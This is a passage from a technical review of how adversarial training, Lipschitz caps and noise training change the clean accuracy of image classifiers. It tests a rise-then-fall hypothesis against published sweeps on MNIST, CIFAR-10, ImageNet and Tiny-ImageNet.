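More data shrinks the rise in accuracy from 17 points to less than half a point, and moves the peak to a smaller budget because there is less estimation error to remove. Adding useless input values makes the rise larger and moves the peak to a larger budget. In Béthune and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep, a small peak appeared with a quarter of the training images or fewer but not with all of them, which fits the prediction that more data shrinks the rise.

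The norm matters as much as the amount of data. If the attacker in the worked example has an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which treats all directions alike. The weights stay proportional to the estimated means, so accuracy neither rises nor gradually falls. It stays at 76% until the budget reaches about 3.5, when every weight becomes zero. However, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that ℓ2 training does raise clean accuracy with logistic or hinge losses and non-separable data. A peak measured under one norm and loss therefore can't be assumed to hold under another.

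These budgets are relative to the class means of invented data, so they can't be converted into steps of a pixel value. The predicted directions of change can still be tested on photographs, by repeating the same sweep of training budgets with training sets of different sizes. As the training set grows, any loss in accuracy should shrink if photographs behave like the staircase problem, and any gain should shrink if they behave like the worked example. If the gain comes from removing noise, it should also be smaller when the ordinary baseline network already has well-tuned regularisation.

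## Experiments that vary the strength of adversarial training

Researchers can test the predictions of the limited-data theory by comparing clean accuracy across training budgets, with ordinary training (a budget of zero) as the control. Convincing evidence of a peak requires a well-tuned control, a measurement of robustness at each budget, and enough repeated runs to tell a small gain from chance, but few experiments have all three.

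### Early gains on simple images and with few labels

In the first reports, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes the slope of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Training a small network on a mixture of original and attacked MNIST digits cut its error on unaltered test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network already used dropout, a standard method of reducing overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. A larger version overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error was 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in a fifth.

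MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the drop in error from 0.94% to 0.77% means 17 fewer misclassified digits. Five runs gave similar results, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, so robustness to this one-step attack rose along with clean accuracy. The experiment compared only one strength of adversarial training with none, so it can show a gain in accuracy but not a peak.

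A penalty on sensitivity gave a similar benefit. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) treats the fast gradient sign method as the ℓ∞ member of a family of penalties on the slope of the loss. The same type of network, trained with dropout and the ℓ2 penalty, had an error of 0.78%. An older type of network trained with the penalty made 93 errors on the test digits, one fewer than the newer type trained with dropout alone. Some flattening therefore seems to help on MNIST.

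Virtual adversarial training produced a clearer rise and fall. For each image, it looks for the small change that most alters the network's output, then penalises that alteration. This requires no correct labels, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), performance on SVHN and CIFAR-10 was best at a middle value of ε, and larger values over-regularised the network. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the method had a test error of about 14.2% (± 0.4 points).

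That peak is evidence that accuracy rises and then falls when labels are scarce, but the curve plots accuracy against a training setting rather than measured robustness. The best ε for CIFAR-10 was also so large that the altered images were "on the verge of total corruption", whereas the usual values allow changes that a person can barely see.

An earlier paper, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), searched for the best ε between 0.2 and 0.4 when only 100 MNIST digits had labels, and between 1.5 and 2.5 when more did. The worked example in the previous section would suggest the opposite, a larger ε when labels are scarcer. One possible reason for the difference is that the method preserves the network's current answers. A network that has seen 100 labels gives many wrong answers, and strong smoothing would spread them.

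### A small loss on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that adversarial training slightly lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large image network of the time, on batches in which half the photographs were attacked, with a perturbation budget drawn at random for each photograph between 0 and 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version of the network.

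Their explanation is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. On a small dataset, where a network fits its training images almost perfectly and the main problem is overfitting, a regulariser reduces test error. ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their training images, so a regulariser could raise training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. This is the same trade-off between bias and variance, with the ImageNet networks already past the peak, where more regularisation lowers accuracy.

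They also compared nine ways of altering the training images, including two kinds of random noise. After 90,000 training steps, ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 76.8%. None of the nine alternatives did better, with accuracies from 74.9% to 76.8%.

The networks weren't robust by current standards. One-step attacks at 16/255 reduced accuracy to 29.5% for the ordinary network and 73.9% for the adversarially trained one. An attack that took many small steps reduced it to 0.7% and 1.5%. The adversarially trained network had lost some clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness to strong attacks.

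Testing with a weak attack can give a misleading measure of robustness. A network trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method correctly labelled 76.6% of clean photographs and 87.0% of attacked ones. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the attack had failed. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the attack, which uses the correct label to compute its changes, leaves a trace of that label in the image, and that the network had learned to detect it. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks.

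### Varying the budget and the size of the training set

Tsipras and colleagues ran the sweeps that most later discussions start from. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the loss and keeps the total change within the budget. They trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet.

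With few training examples, adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the gain shrank, and the adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate than the ordinary ones. The paper's explanation is that attacked images act as extra training data, which helps when real data are scarce. The MNIST result matches the worked example.

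The evidence on CIFAR-10 is more mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training had little benefit even with few images and reduced accuracy with many, but Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. The two teams used different networks and budgets, and neither result establishes whether the loss grows or shrinks with more data.

The next table gives the results on the full training sets. Ordinarily trained networks had a clean accuracy of 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. "Mixed" networks trained on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. The last two columns give accuracy under attack at that row's budget.

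| Dataset and norm | Budget | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, mixed | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 99.36% | 99.43% | 95.05% | 29.45% |
| | 0.2 | 98.99% | 99.22% | 92.86% | 0.05% |
| | 0.3 | 97.37% | 99.17% | 89.92% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 99.41% | 99.35% | 97.70% | 94.67% |
| | 1.5 | 99.24% | 99.29% | 88.59% | 56.42% |
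| | 2.5 | 97.79% | 99.12% | 63.73% | 46.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| | 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| | 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20/255 | 91.77% | 92.04% | 84.70% | 45.60% |
| | 80/255 | 88.38% | 88.95% | 68.69% | 8.80% |
| | 320/255 | 75.75% | 81.74% | 39.76% | 3.30% |

On MNIST, clean accuracy rises and then falls under both norms, though Tsipras and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a consistent decrease. The rise is only 5 test digits under ℓ∞ and 10 under ℓ2, where the ordinary network made 69 errors and the best robust one made 59. If those two sets of errors didn't overlap at all, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 11. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so the rise could easily be noise. The fall of 1.5 to 1.9 points at the largest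 budgets is far too big to be noise.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy at every budget. The smallest ℓ2 budget comes closest to improving robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls by 0.4 points, while robust accuracy nearly doubles, from 45.6% to 84.7%. Mixed training reduces the drop in clean accuracy to 0.16 points, with slightly lower robustness.

The size of the losses doesn't fit the unlimited-data theory very well. In Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' Gaussian model, doubling a small budget roughly quadruples the loss. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, each doubling multiplied the loss by only about 2.2, from 2.6 points to 5.7 and then 12.6. Either 2/255 is already too large for the theory's small-budget formula, or much of the loss has another cause, such as poor generalisation.

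### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known accuracy gain on a large dataset in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They traced earlier losses on ImageNet to batch normalisation, a layer in most image networks. The layer subtracts the average of each internal feature and divides by its standard deviation. It computes these statistics from the current batch of images during training and uses stored averages afterwards. Attacked images produce different statistics from ordinary ones, so averages over a mixture suit neither.

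Their method, AdvProp, gives a network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set and an auxiliary one, which share all the other weights. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of unaltered photographs and attack the network, with its auxiliary set in use, to make altered copies.
2. Pass the unaltered photographs through the main set and the altered copies through the auxiliary set.
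3. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to lower the total.

After training, they discard the auxiliary set, so the finished network handles every image with statistics from unaltered photographs.

The AdvProp experiments used EfficientNets, a family of networks that share a design and grow in size from B0 to B7. The figures are clean accuracies on ImageNet, in percent. The control networks already used AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen distortions such as rotation and shearing.

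| Network | Ordinary training | ε = 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| B1 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| B2 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| B4 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

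The accuracy of the smallest network, B0, rises and then falls as the training budget grows, following the proposed curve. It is 0.3 points above ordinary training at 1/255 and below it at 4/255. Larger networks do best at larger budgets, and B7 was still improving at 6/255, where it reached 85.3%. The reason may be that adversarial training prevents overfitting, which is more likely in larger networks. Xie and colleagues suggest instead that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strongly altered images.

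#### How much of the gain comes from AdvProp

Separate normalisation isn't always necessary. When mixed training used one set of normalisation layers for all images, B7 reached 85.1% with a budget of 4/255 and 85.0% with 6/255, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training. B0 did badly, reaching about 76.2% with a budget of 4/255. Training on attacked images alone was worse still, reducing B3's accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%.

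ResNets reacted differently. At 4/255, mixed training made all four of them less accurate, while AdvProp made all four more accurate.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

The same budget on the same dataset can therefore raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on the architecture and normalisation, so no threshold in the budget alone could separate the gains from the losses.

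Part of AdvProp's benefit overlaps with that of other regularisers. With simple image preparation and no AutoAugment, AdvProp at 4/255 raised accuracy by 0.9 points for B7 and 0.3 for B0. When added to AutoAugment, it raised B7's accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered B0's by 0.2. The gain is smaller when the control is better tuned, as expected under the limited-data theory, but B7 keeps most of it.

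#### Which differences are too small to trust

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so 0.1 percentage points of accuracy is 50 photographs. Suppose exactly one of two networks is right on 5% of the set, or 2,500 photographs. If a coin toss decided which network was right on each of these, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of 50 photographs, or 0.1 points. At 10% disagreement, it would be 0.14 points. Accuracy also varies between training runs, and Xie and colleagues give a single figure for each setting.

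By this standard, B7's changes from 85.2% to 85.3% with AdvProp and from 85.1% to 85.0% with mixed training are too small to interpret. Its gain of 0.7 points over ordinary training is much too large to be sampling noise. B0's rise of 0.3 points is borderline, but its fall of 0.5 points from 1/255 to 4/255 is less likely to be noise. Each network's best budget was chosen using the same photographs that measured its accuracy, which slightly inflates the accuracy at that budget. Still, all eight networks did better at 1/255 than with ordinary training, which is harder to attribute to chance.

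#### Whether the more accurate networks were robust

Xie and colleagues tested their networks on three harder collections: photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, unaltered photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, and photographs repainted in the style of artworks. AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on the unaltered photographs and from 21.8% to 26.6% on the repainted ones, and it lowered B7's average error on the corrupted ones. They did not report accuracy under attack, which is what robustness means in the hypothesis.

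One of their checks suggests that the robust version of the network is a different and less accurate classifier. They took networks trained with AdvProp and switched them to the auxiliary normalisation layers, which had processed only attacked images during training. Clean accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 83.3% for B7 and from 77.1% to 73.7% for B0, in both cases to below the accuracy reached with ordinary training.

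*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) tested the same design under attack. A ResNet-152 was trained on ImageNet at 16/255, using an attack that aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, and then tested with 2,000 steps of that attack. The robust accuracies would be lower against an attacker who accepts any wrong class, because that task is easier.

| Training of ResNet-152 | Normalisation used in testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
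|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | Single set | 78.9% | – |
| Both kinds, separate sets | Set for unaltered images | 79.3% | – |
| Both kinds, separate sets | Set for attacked images | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Attacked images only | Single set | 62.3% | 39.2% |

With one set of layers, the network gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy. With the other, it resisted attacks on 38.3% of photographs but lost 14.5 points of clean accuracy. The gain and the robustness therefore came from different classifiers, although both used the same filters. Xie and Yuille do not report how accurate the first classifier was under attack, so AdvProp's gain can't be placed on a curve of clean accuracy against robustness.

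When Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its normalisation layers on unaltered ones, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, so most of the lost accuracy could be recovered without changing the filters. A 638-layer network trained on attacked images had a clean accuracy of 68.7%, about six points more than the 152-layer version. Ordinary networks had almost stopped benefiting from extra layers, so a shortage of capacity must explain some of the accuracy lost when training on attacked images.

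### Sweeps from 2026

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, tested the small budgets missing from the SORA comparison. They trained ResNet-18 and the wider, deeper WideResNet-28-10 at five ℓ∞ budgets on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
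|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.09 | 93.09 | 91.11 | 88.51 | 84.07 |
| | WideResNet | 95.37 | 94.67 | 93.22 | 90.91 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.42 | 69.83 | 66.11 | 61.08 | 55.62 |
| | WideResNet | 78.38 | 74.54 | 71.43 | 67.18 | 60.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.40 | 60.23 | 58.17 | 55.44 | 51.50 |
| | WideResNet | 69.84 | 69.08 | 67.50 | 64.43 | 59.82 |

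In all six series, each increase in training strength lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rises from zero to 20.5%, 28.7%, 36.6% and then 43.1%. These results contradict the rise-then-fall hypothesis for all six families, at least at the budgets tested.

All the networks used one training recipe, and Hou and Liu report a single result for each setting. Neither weakness makes the hypothesis much more plausible. A poorly tuned control would have made a peak easier to find, and most of the losses in accuracy are far larger than the expected variation between runs.

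Accuracy could still peak at a budget below 1/255. Xing and colleagues estimated that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 starts to behave differently from ordinary training at about 0.5/255, and none of these sweeps tested a budget that small. The Tiny-ImageNet results leave the most room for such a peak, because ResNet-18 lost only 0.17 points at 1/255, or 17 of 10,000 test photographs. On CIFAR-100, the same network had already lost 5.6 points at 1/255. For a peak to exist there, accuracy would have to rise and then fall sharply within one step of a pixel value, a range too narrow to matter much in practice.

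The same paper also reports a peak in accuracy at an intermediate training strength, but for text. Hou and Liu trained a language model to sort news articles by topic and attacked it by swapping words for similar ones. As the training strength rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on unaltered articles was 94.2%, 94.1%, 94.5%, 94.3%, 93.4% and 93.1%. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 7.9% to 23.3%. A rise of 0.3 points in single runs is weak evidence of a peak, and we can infer little about images from it.

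#### One network for several budgets

Hou and Liu's main proposal is a network that takes the budget ε as an input. A small added module converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel, a group of related internal features. During training, ε varies at random and is often zero. At test time, the user can adjust ε.

This setting can be varied without changing the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy again fell as robustness rose. Raising the setting from 0 to 1/255 and then to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 93.85% to 92.86% and then to 87.44%, while accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 11.68% to 22.16% and then to 45.16%.

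The adjustable network set to 8/255 was more accurate than one trained only at 8/255, both on clean images (87.44% against 84.07%) and under attack (45.16% against 43.10%). Almost a third of the 11 points of clean accuracy lost by the network trained only at 8/255 was therefore not necessary for its robustness. But even when set to zero, the adjustable network was less accurate than the ordinary one in all six combinations of dataset and architecture, by 0.8 to 5.4 points.

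The module's average scale fell in every one of the 16 layers as ε rose, for example from 1.032 to just under 1 in the first layer. Hou and Liu interpret this as the network suppressing unstable features. The drop looks like flattening but is poor evidence that flattening causes the loss of accuracy, because shrinking all the class scores by the same factor changes no prediction, and the module also changes the shifts and adjusts channels differently.

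### Trade-off settings and methods that improve both accuracies

Some training methods control robustness with a weight in the loss as well as a budget. The best known is TRADES, from the 2019 paper by Zhang, Xing and colleagues that split robust error into clean error and boundary error. In the form where a larger weight λ means more robustness, its loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(F_\theta(x),F_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

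where $D$ measures how much the network's output changes. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards stable answers whether or not they are correct. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. MART, a related method, gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies, and trains on attacked images whatever its λ.

Hou and Liu tested two settings of each method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

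| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 2/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 43.10% |
| TRADES, λ = 0.2 | 91.49% | 27.58% | 3.31% |
| TRADES, λ = 2 | 81.92% | 73.51% | 41.50% |
| MART, λ = 0.5 | 82.29% | 73.66% | 42.25% |
| MART, λ = 5 | 80.92% | 73.46% | 44.85% |

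Two settings are too few to trace a curve, but all four networks are less accurate than the control. TRADES with a low weight has nearly the same clean accuracy as adversarial training at 2/255 but is far less robust, so a network can lose clean accuracy and gain little robustness. How much accuracy a network loses for a given amount of robustness depends heavily on the method.

Newer methods reduce that loss of accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from networks already trained on ImageNet and adjust only the 5% of weights in the main layers that respond most to attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, their method had 3.0 points more clean accuracy and 2.8 points more accuracy under attack than LoRA, a common way of adjusting a large network by training relatively few weights. They still describe the trade-off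 between clean accuracy and robustness as persistent. Because they used a single attack budget, 8/255, their results can't show whether accuracy peaks as the budget changes.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) improved on standard adversarial training without a pretrained network. They began with images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but misclassified after an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbation budget for these images during training from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or zero barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable small budget improved clean accuracy. Reducing it for all the other images badly damaged robustness.

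The method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller changes for images near the decision boundary. It also makes two distorted versions of each image, attacks both and blends the results. It trains the network so that its output on this blend matches the blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. The table gives averages of three runs at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

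| Dataset | Network | Clean, standard | Clean, RAAT | Robust, standard | Robust, RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| | WideResNet | 87.49% | 87.54% | 50.96% | 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56% | 58.53% | 25.02% | 25.65% |
| | WideResNet | 59.95% | 59.89% | 27.27% | 27.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32% | 46.77% | 17.07% | 17.88% |
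| | WideResNet | 47.79% | 49.32% | 20.00% | 21.30% |

Robust accuracy rose in all six comparisons. Clean accuracy rose clearly in four, and in the other two the difference was smaller than the spread between runs, which was 0.1 to 0.4 points throughout. Both accuracies can therefore rise together, but only relative to another robust network. Wang and colleagues did not include an ordinary network, but Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18 was 11 to 17 points more accurate than RAAT's on the same three datasets. That gap is far too wide to be explained by differences in training recipe. No robust network from RAAT or any of the 2026 image sweeps had higher clean accuracy than a well-tuned ordinary one.

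Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to decision boundaries that are too complicated, not too flat. They argue that adversarial training protects a region around each training image, and the boundary has to wind between these regions in ways that don't suit new images. The staircase problem works in a similar way. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training straightens boundaries, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' explanation. But that finding covers only correctly classified images, and the boundary may still be winding around the images that robust networks misclassify.

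## Experiments that limit a classifier's slope or train it on noise

Adversarial training changes the slope of a network's scores only indirectly, so the drop in accuracy it causes could come from flattening, winding boundaries or a shortage of data. Other experiments control smoothness more directly, by building a slope limit into the network or adding random noise to its images. In the experiment with the widest range of slope limits, clean accuracy fell every time the limit became tighter. In a study of training noise, a little noise raised clean accuracy slightly and more noise lowered it, but the researchers did not measure the slope.

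### Networks trained at different slope limits

*LiST* compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Lipschitz constants capped at values from 1 to 128. The slope of the whole network cannot exceed the product of its layers' limits. Tightening the cap affects the loss in the same way as lowering the temperature in Béthune and colleagues' sweep. The *LiST* sweep uses a larger network and includes much looser settings.

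The table is ordered from the loosest cap to the tightest. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs, except those in the last column, which are percentage points. A network's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses.

| Cap on the Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, ℓ2 36/255 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 92.95 | 0.28 | – | +4.7 |
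| 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 | +5.5 |
| 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 | 30.83 | +1.5 |
| 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 | 47.20 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 | −13.5 |
| 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 | −23.0 |

Clean accuracy drops at every step, each time by much more than the spread between runs of about 0.2 points. Béthune and colleagues' sweep had left open whether accuracy would fall again at looser settings, but here it was still rising at 128. The standard network is 4.4 points more accurate still, though some of that gap may come from the architecture, since its layers differ from those of the capped networks.

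Accuracy under attack peaks at a cap of 4, much as it peaked at an intermediate temperature in Béthune and colleagues' sweep. As the cap is lowered from 4 to 1, accuracy under attack falls by four points and clean accuracy falls by 15. These drops fit the rise-then-fall hypothesis, in which a classifier that is too flat loses accuracy, but clean accuracy does not rise first as the hypothesis predicts.

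A trained network's true slope may be lower than the cap. But a cap of 1 was clearly restrictive. The network was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of only about 40%, as expected if the cap kept its class scores too close together.

Capping the slope everywhere also yields less robustness than adversarial training does at a similar clean accuracy. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 86.99% clean accuracy, almost the same as the network capped at 32, but its accuracy under attack was 61.88%, 20 points higher.

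*LipSSD* also compares object-detection networks with and without slope limits. It measures mean average precision, which is higher when a network finds the right objects in the right places. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 categories, the score fell from 78.7 without a limit to 65.1 with a loose one and 56.6 with a tight one. The corresponding scores were 79.8, 80.0 and 76.8 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and 95.1, 95.4 and 94.8 on LARD, a set of airport runways. The rises on KITTI and LARD are only 0.2 and 0.3 points, with one figure per network, so it is safer to treat the scores with no limit and a loose limit as level. The results suggest that the loss in score from a slope limit depends heavily on the task.

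### The slope that gives the best calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In the *LiST* sweep, this error fell from 5.5% at a cap of 128 to 1.6% at a cap of 32, then rose to 23% at a cap of 1.

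*LiST* proposes a training method that finds the best-calibrated cap automatically. After each pass through the training data, the method computes the temperature $T$ by which the scores should be divided to give the best calibration on held-out images. It then updates the cap:

$$L_{\text{new}}=\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{T}.$$

The cap tightens when a network is overconfident ($T$ above 1) and loosens when it is underconfident ($T$ below 1). On CIFAR-10, runs that started with caps between 0.01 and 10 all ended with caps near 35, within 3% of one another. The resulting networks had a calibration error of 0.79% and a clean accuracy of 86.59%.

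Calibration is therefore best at an intermediate slope, but clean accuracy is not, since the network capped at 128 is two points more accurate. The calibration curve might seem to support the hypothesis if "performance" is taken to mean calibration. The overconfidence of the network capped at 128 is also easy to correct after training, by dividing all its scores by a constant, which changes no labels. Good calibration doesn't require any particular accuracy. When the loss was set to require wider gaps between class scores, the same method produced a network with a calibration error of 1.17% but a clean accuracy of only 76.93%.

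Temperature and slope are interchangeable for a finished network, but a slope limit imposed during training also affects what the network learns. Multiplying the scores of the network capped at 1 by about 1.85, the best correction, raises its slope limit by the same factor and improves its calibration, but leaves its accuracy at 63%. A network trained with a cap of 32 has similarly good calibration and an accuracy of 87%.

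The best-calibrated cap shrank with the training set, from 34.7 with 50,000 images to 15.7 with 10,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. With fewer images, a network can fit its training set closely and become overconfident at a gentler slope. The limited-data theory suggests that clean accuracy could peak under these conditions, and Béthune and colleagues saw a small peak with a quarter of the data or less. *LiST* reports only the automatically chosen cap for each smaller training set, so its results can't confirm that peak.

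### What holds slope-limited networks back

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that slope-limited networks mainly lack data. They first tested whether the slope limit itself was to blame. They built one architecture with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and trained it with a loss that divides the class scores $s$ by

$$\operatorname{std}(s)+t,$$

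where $\operatorname{std}(s)$ is the spread of the scores for that image and $t$ is a setting. With $t=0$, the size of the scores doesn't matter, because the loss rescales them. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. With $t=0.1$, scores much smaller than 0.1 count for little, so the network has to separate the classes by a real margin. Clean accuracy was then 76.8% and certified accuracy 61.7%.

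Both networks have the same slope limit, but their clean accuracies differ by 16 points. This supports Béthune and colleagues' conclusion that how much a slope limit harms accuracy depends on the loss function.

The second possible explanation was that slope-limited networks have too little capacity. Prach and Lampert trained such networks for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10 without the usual random crops and flips. A simple fully connected network correctly labelled nearly every training image, with certified robustness to changes of length 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. It did much worse on test images at every size of change. So the networks have enough capacity to be accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but they fail to carry this over to new ones.

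Each doubling of the training set reliably added about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with total computation held fixed. More computation on the same data brought diminishing gains. The best slope-limited network that Prach and Lampert cite, from another team, used a million extra artificial images and reached 78.1% certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert's own network, trained without those images, reached about 62%.

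#### Why robust classifiers might need more data

They also prove that the amount of extra data needed can be very large. Their construction depends on the size of the training set. For 50,000 examples, each input has 22 values that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. A 23rd value is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.

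An ordinary classifier can read the label from the tiny value and be right every time. An attacker can set that value to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the rule. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the classifier can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most about 51%. A table listing every combination would be perfectly accurate and robust, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the missing data.

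Prach and Lampert tested whether photographs have anything like the tiny value. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and trained an ordinary network and a slope-limited one on what remained. The last two columns show percentages of test images.

| Directions kept | Share of total variation | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, slope-limited network |
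|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94 | 62 |
| First 512 | 98% | 91 | 61 |
| First 16 | 72% | 43 | 31 |
| Last 2,560 | 2% | 85 | 9 |
| First 16 and last 2,560 | 74% | 86 | 35 |

The last 2,560 directions hold only 2% of the variation, which is too faint for a robust classifier to rely on, but an ordinary network still gets 85% accuracy from them. Tsipras and colleagues assumed in their theorem that useful features of this kind exist, and this experiment shows that real photographs contain them.

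It is less clear how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring the faint directions. An ordinary network restricted to the first 512 directions reaches 91%, three points below its accuracy with all directions, so most of the information in the faint directions is also available in the first 512. The network trained with $t=0.1$ was 16 points less accurate than its twin. Either it also had to ignore weaker directions among the first 512, or it learned less from the strong ones than an ordinary network does. The second explanation better fits the results on adding training data, since more photographs would not make a faint direction stronger.

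### Training on random noise

In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on data with random noise added to each input value. They drew the noise uniformly from between −ε and ε, and varied ε separately in training and testing. For CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet 20 times at each noise level. A training noise of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 steps in a colour value. The last column shows the relative change in accuracy when test images also receive noise of up to 0.106 (27/255), half the measured class separation.

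| Training noise ε | Clean accuracy | Change with noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.68% | −35.4% |
| 0.01 | 91.93% | −34.0% |
| 0.02 | 91.92% | −26.5% |
| 0.03 | 91.31% | −18.8% |
| 0.05 | 90.43% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.65% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.05% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 81.99% | +2.7% |

This has the shape of the proposed curve, with resistance to noise rising throughout. But clean accuracy rises by only a quarter of a point, and the 95% confidence interval for each average is about 0.3 points either way, so Siedel and colleagues treat the rise as a suggestion. The control was also weak. They trained for only 30 passes, and their ordinary network reached 91.7%, well below the 95.4% that Hou and Liu's ordinary WideResNet of the same size achieved. Extra regularisation might not help a better-trained network.

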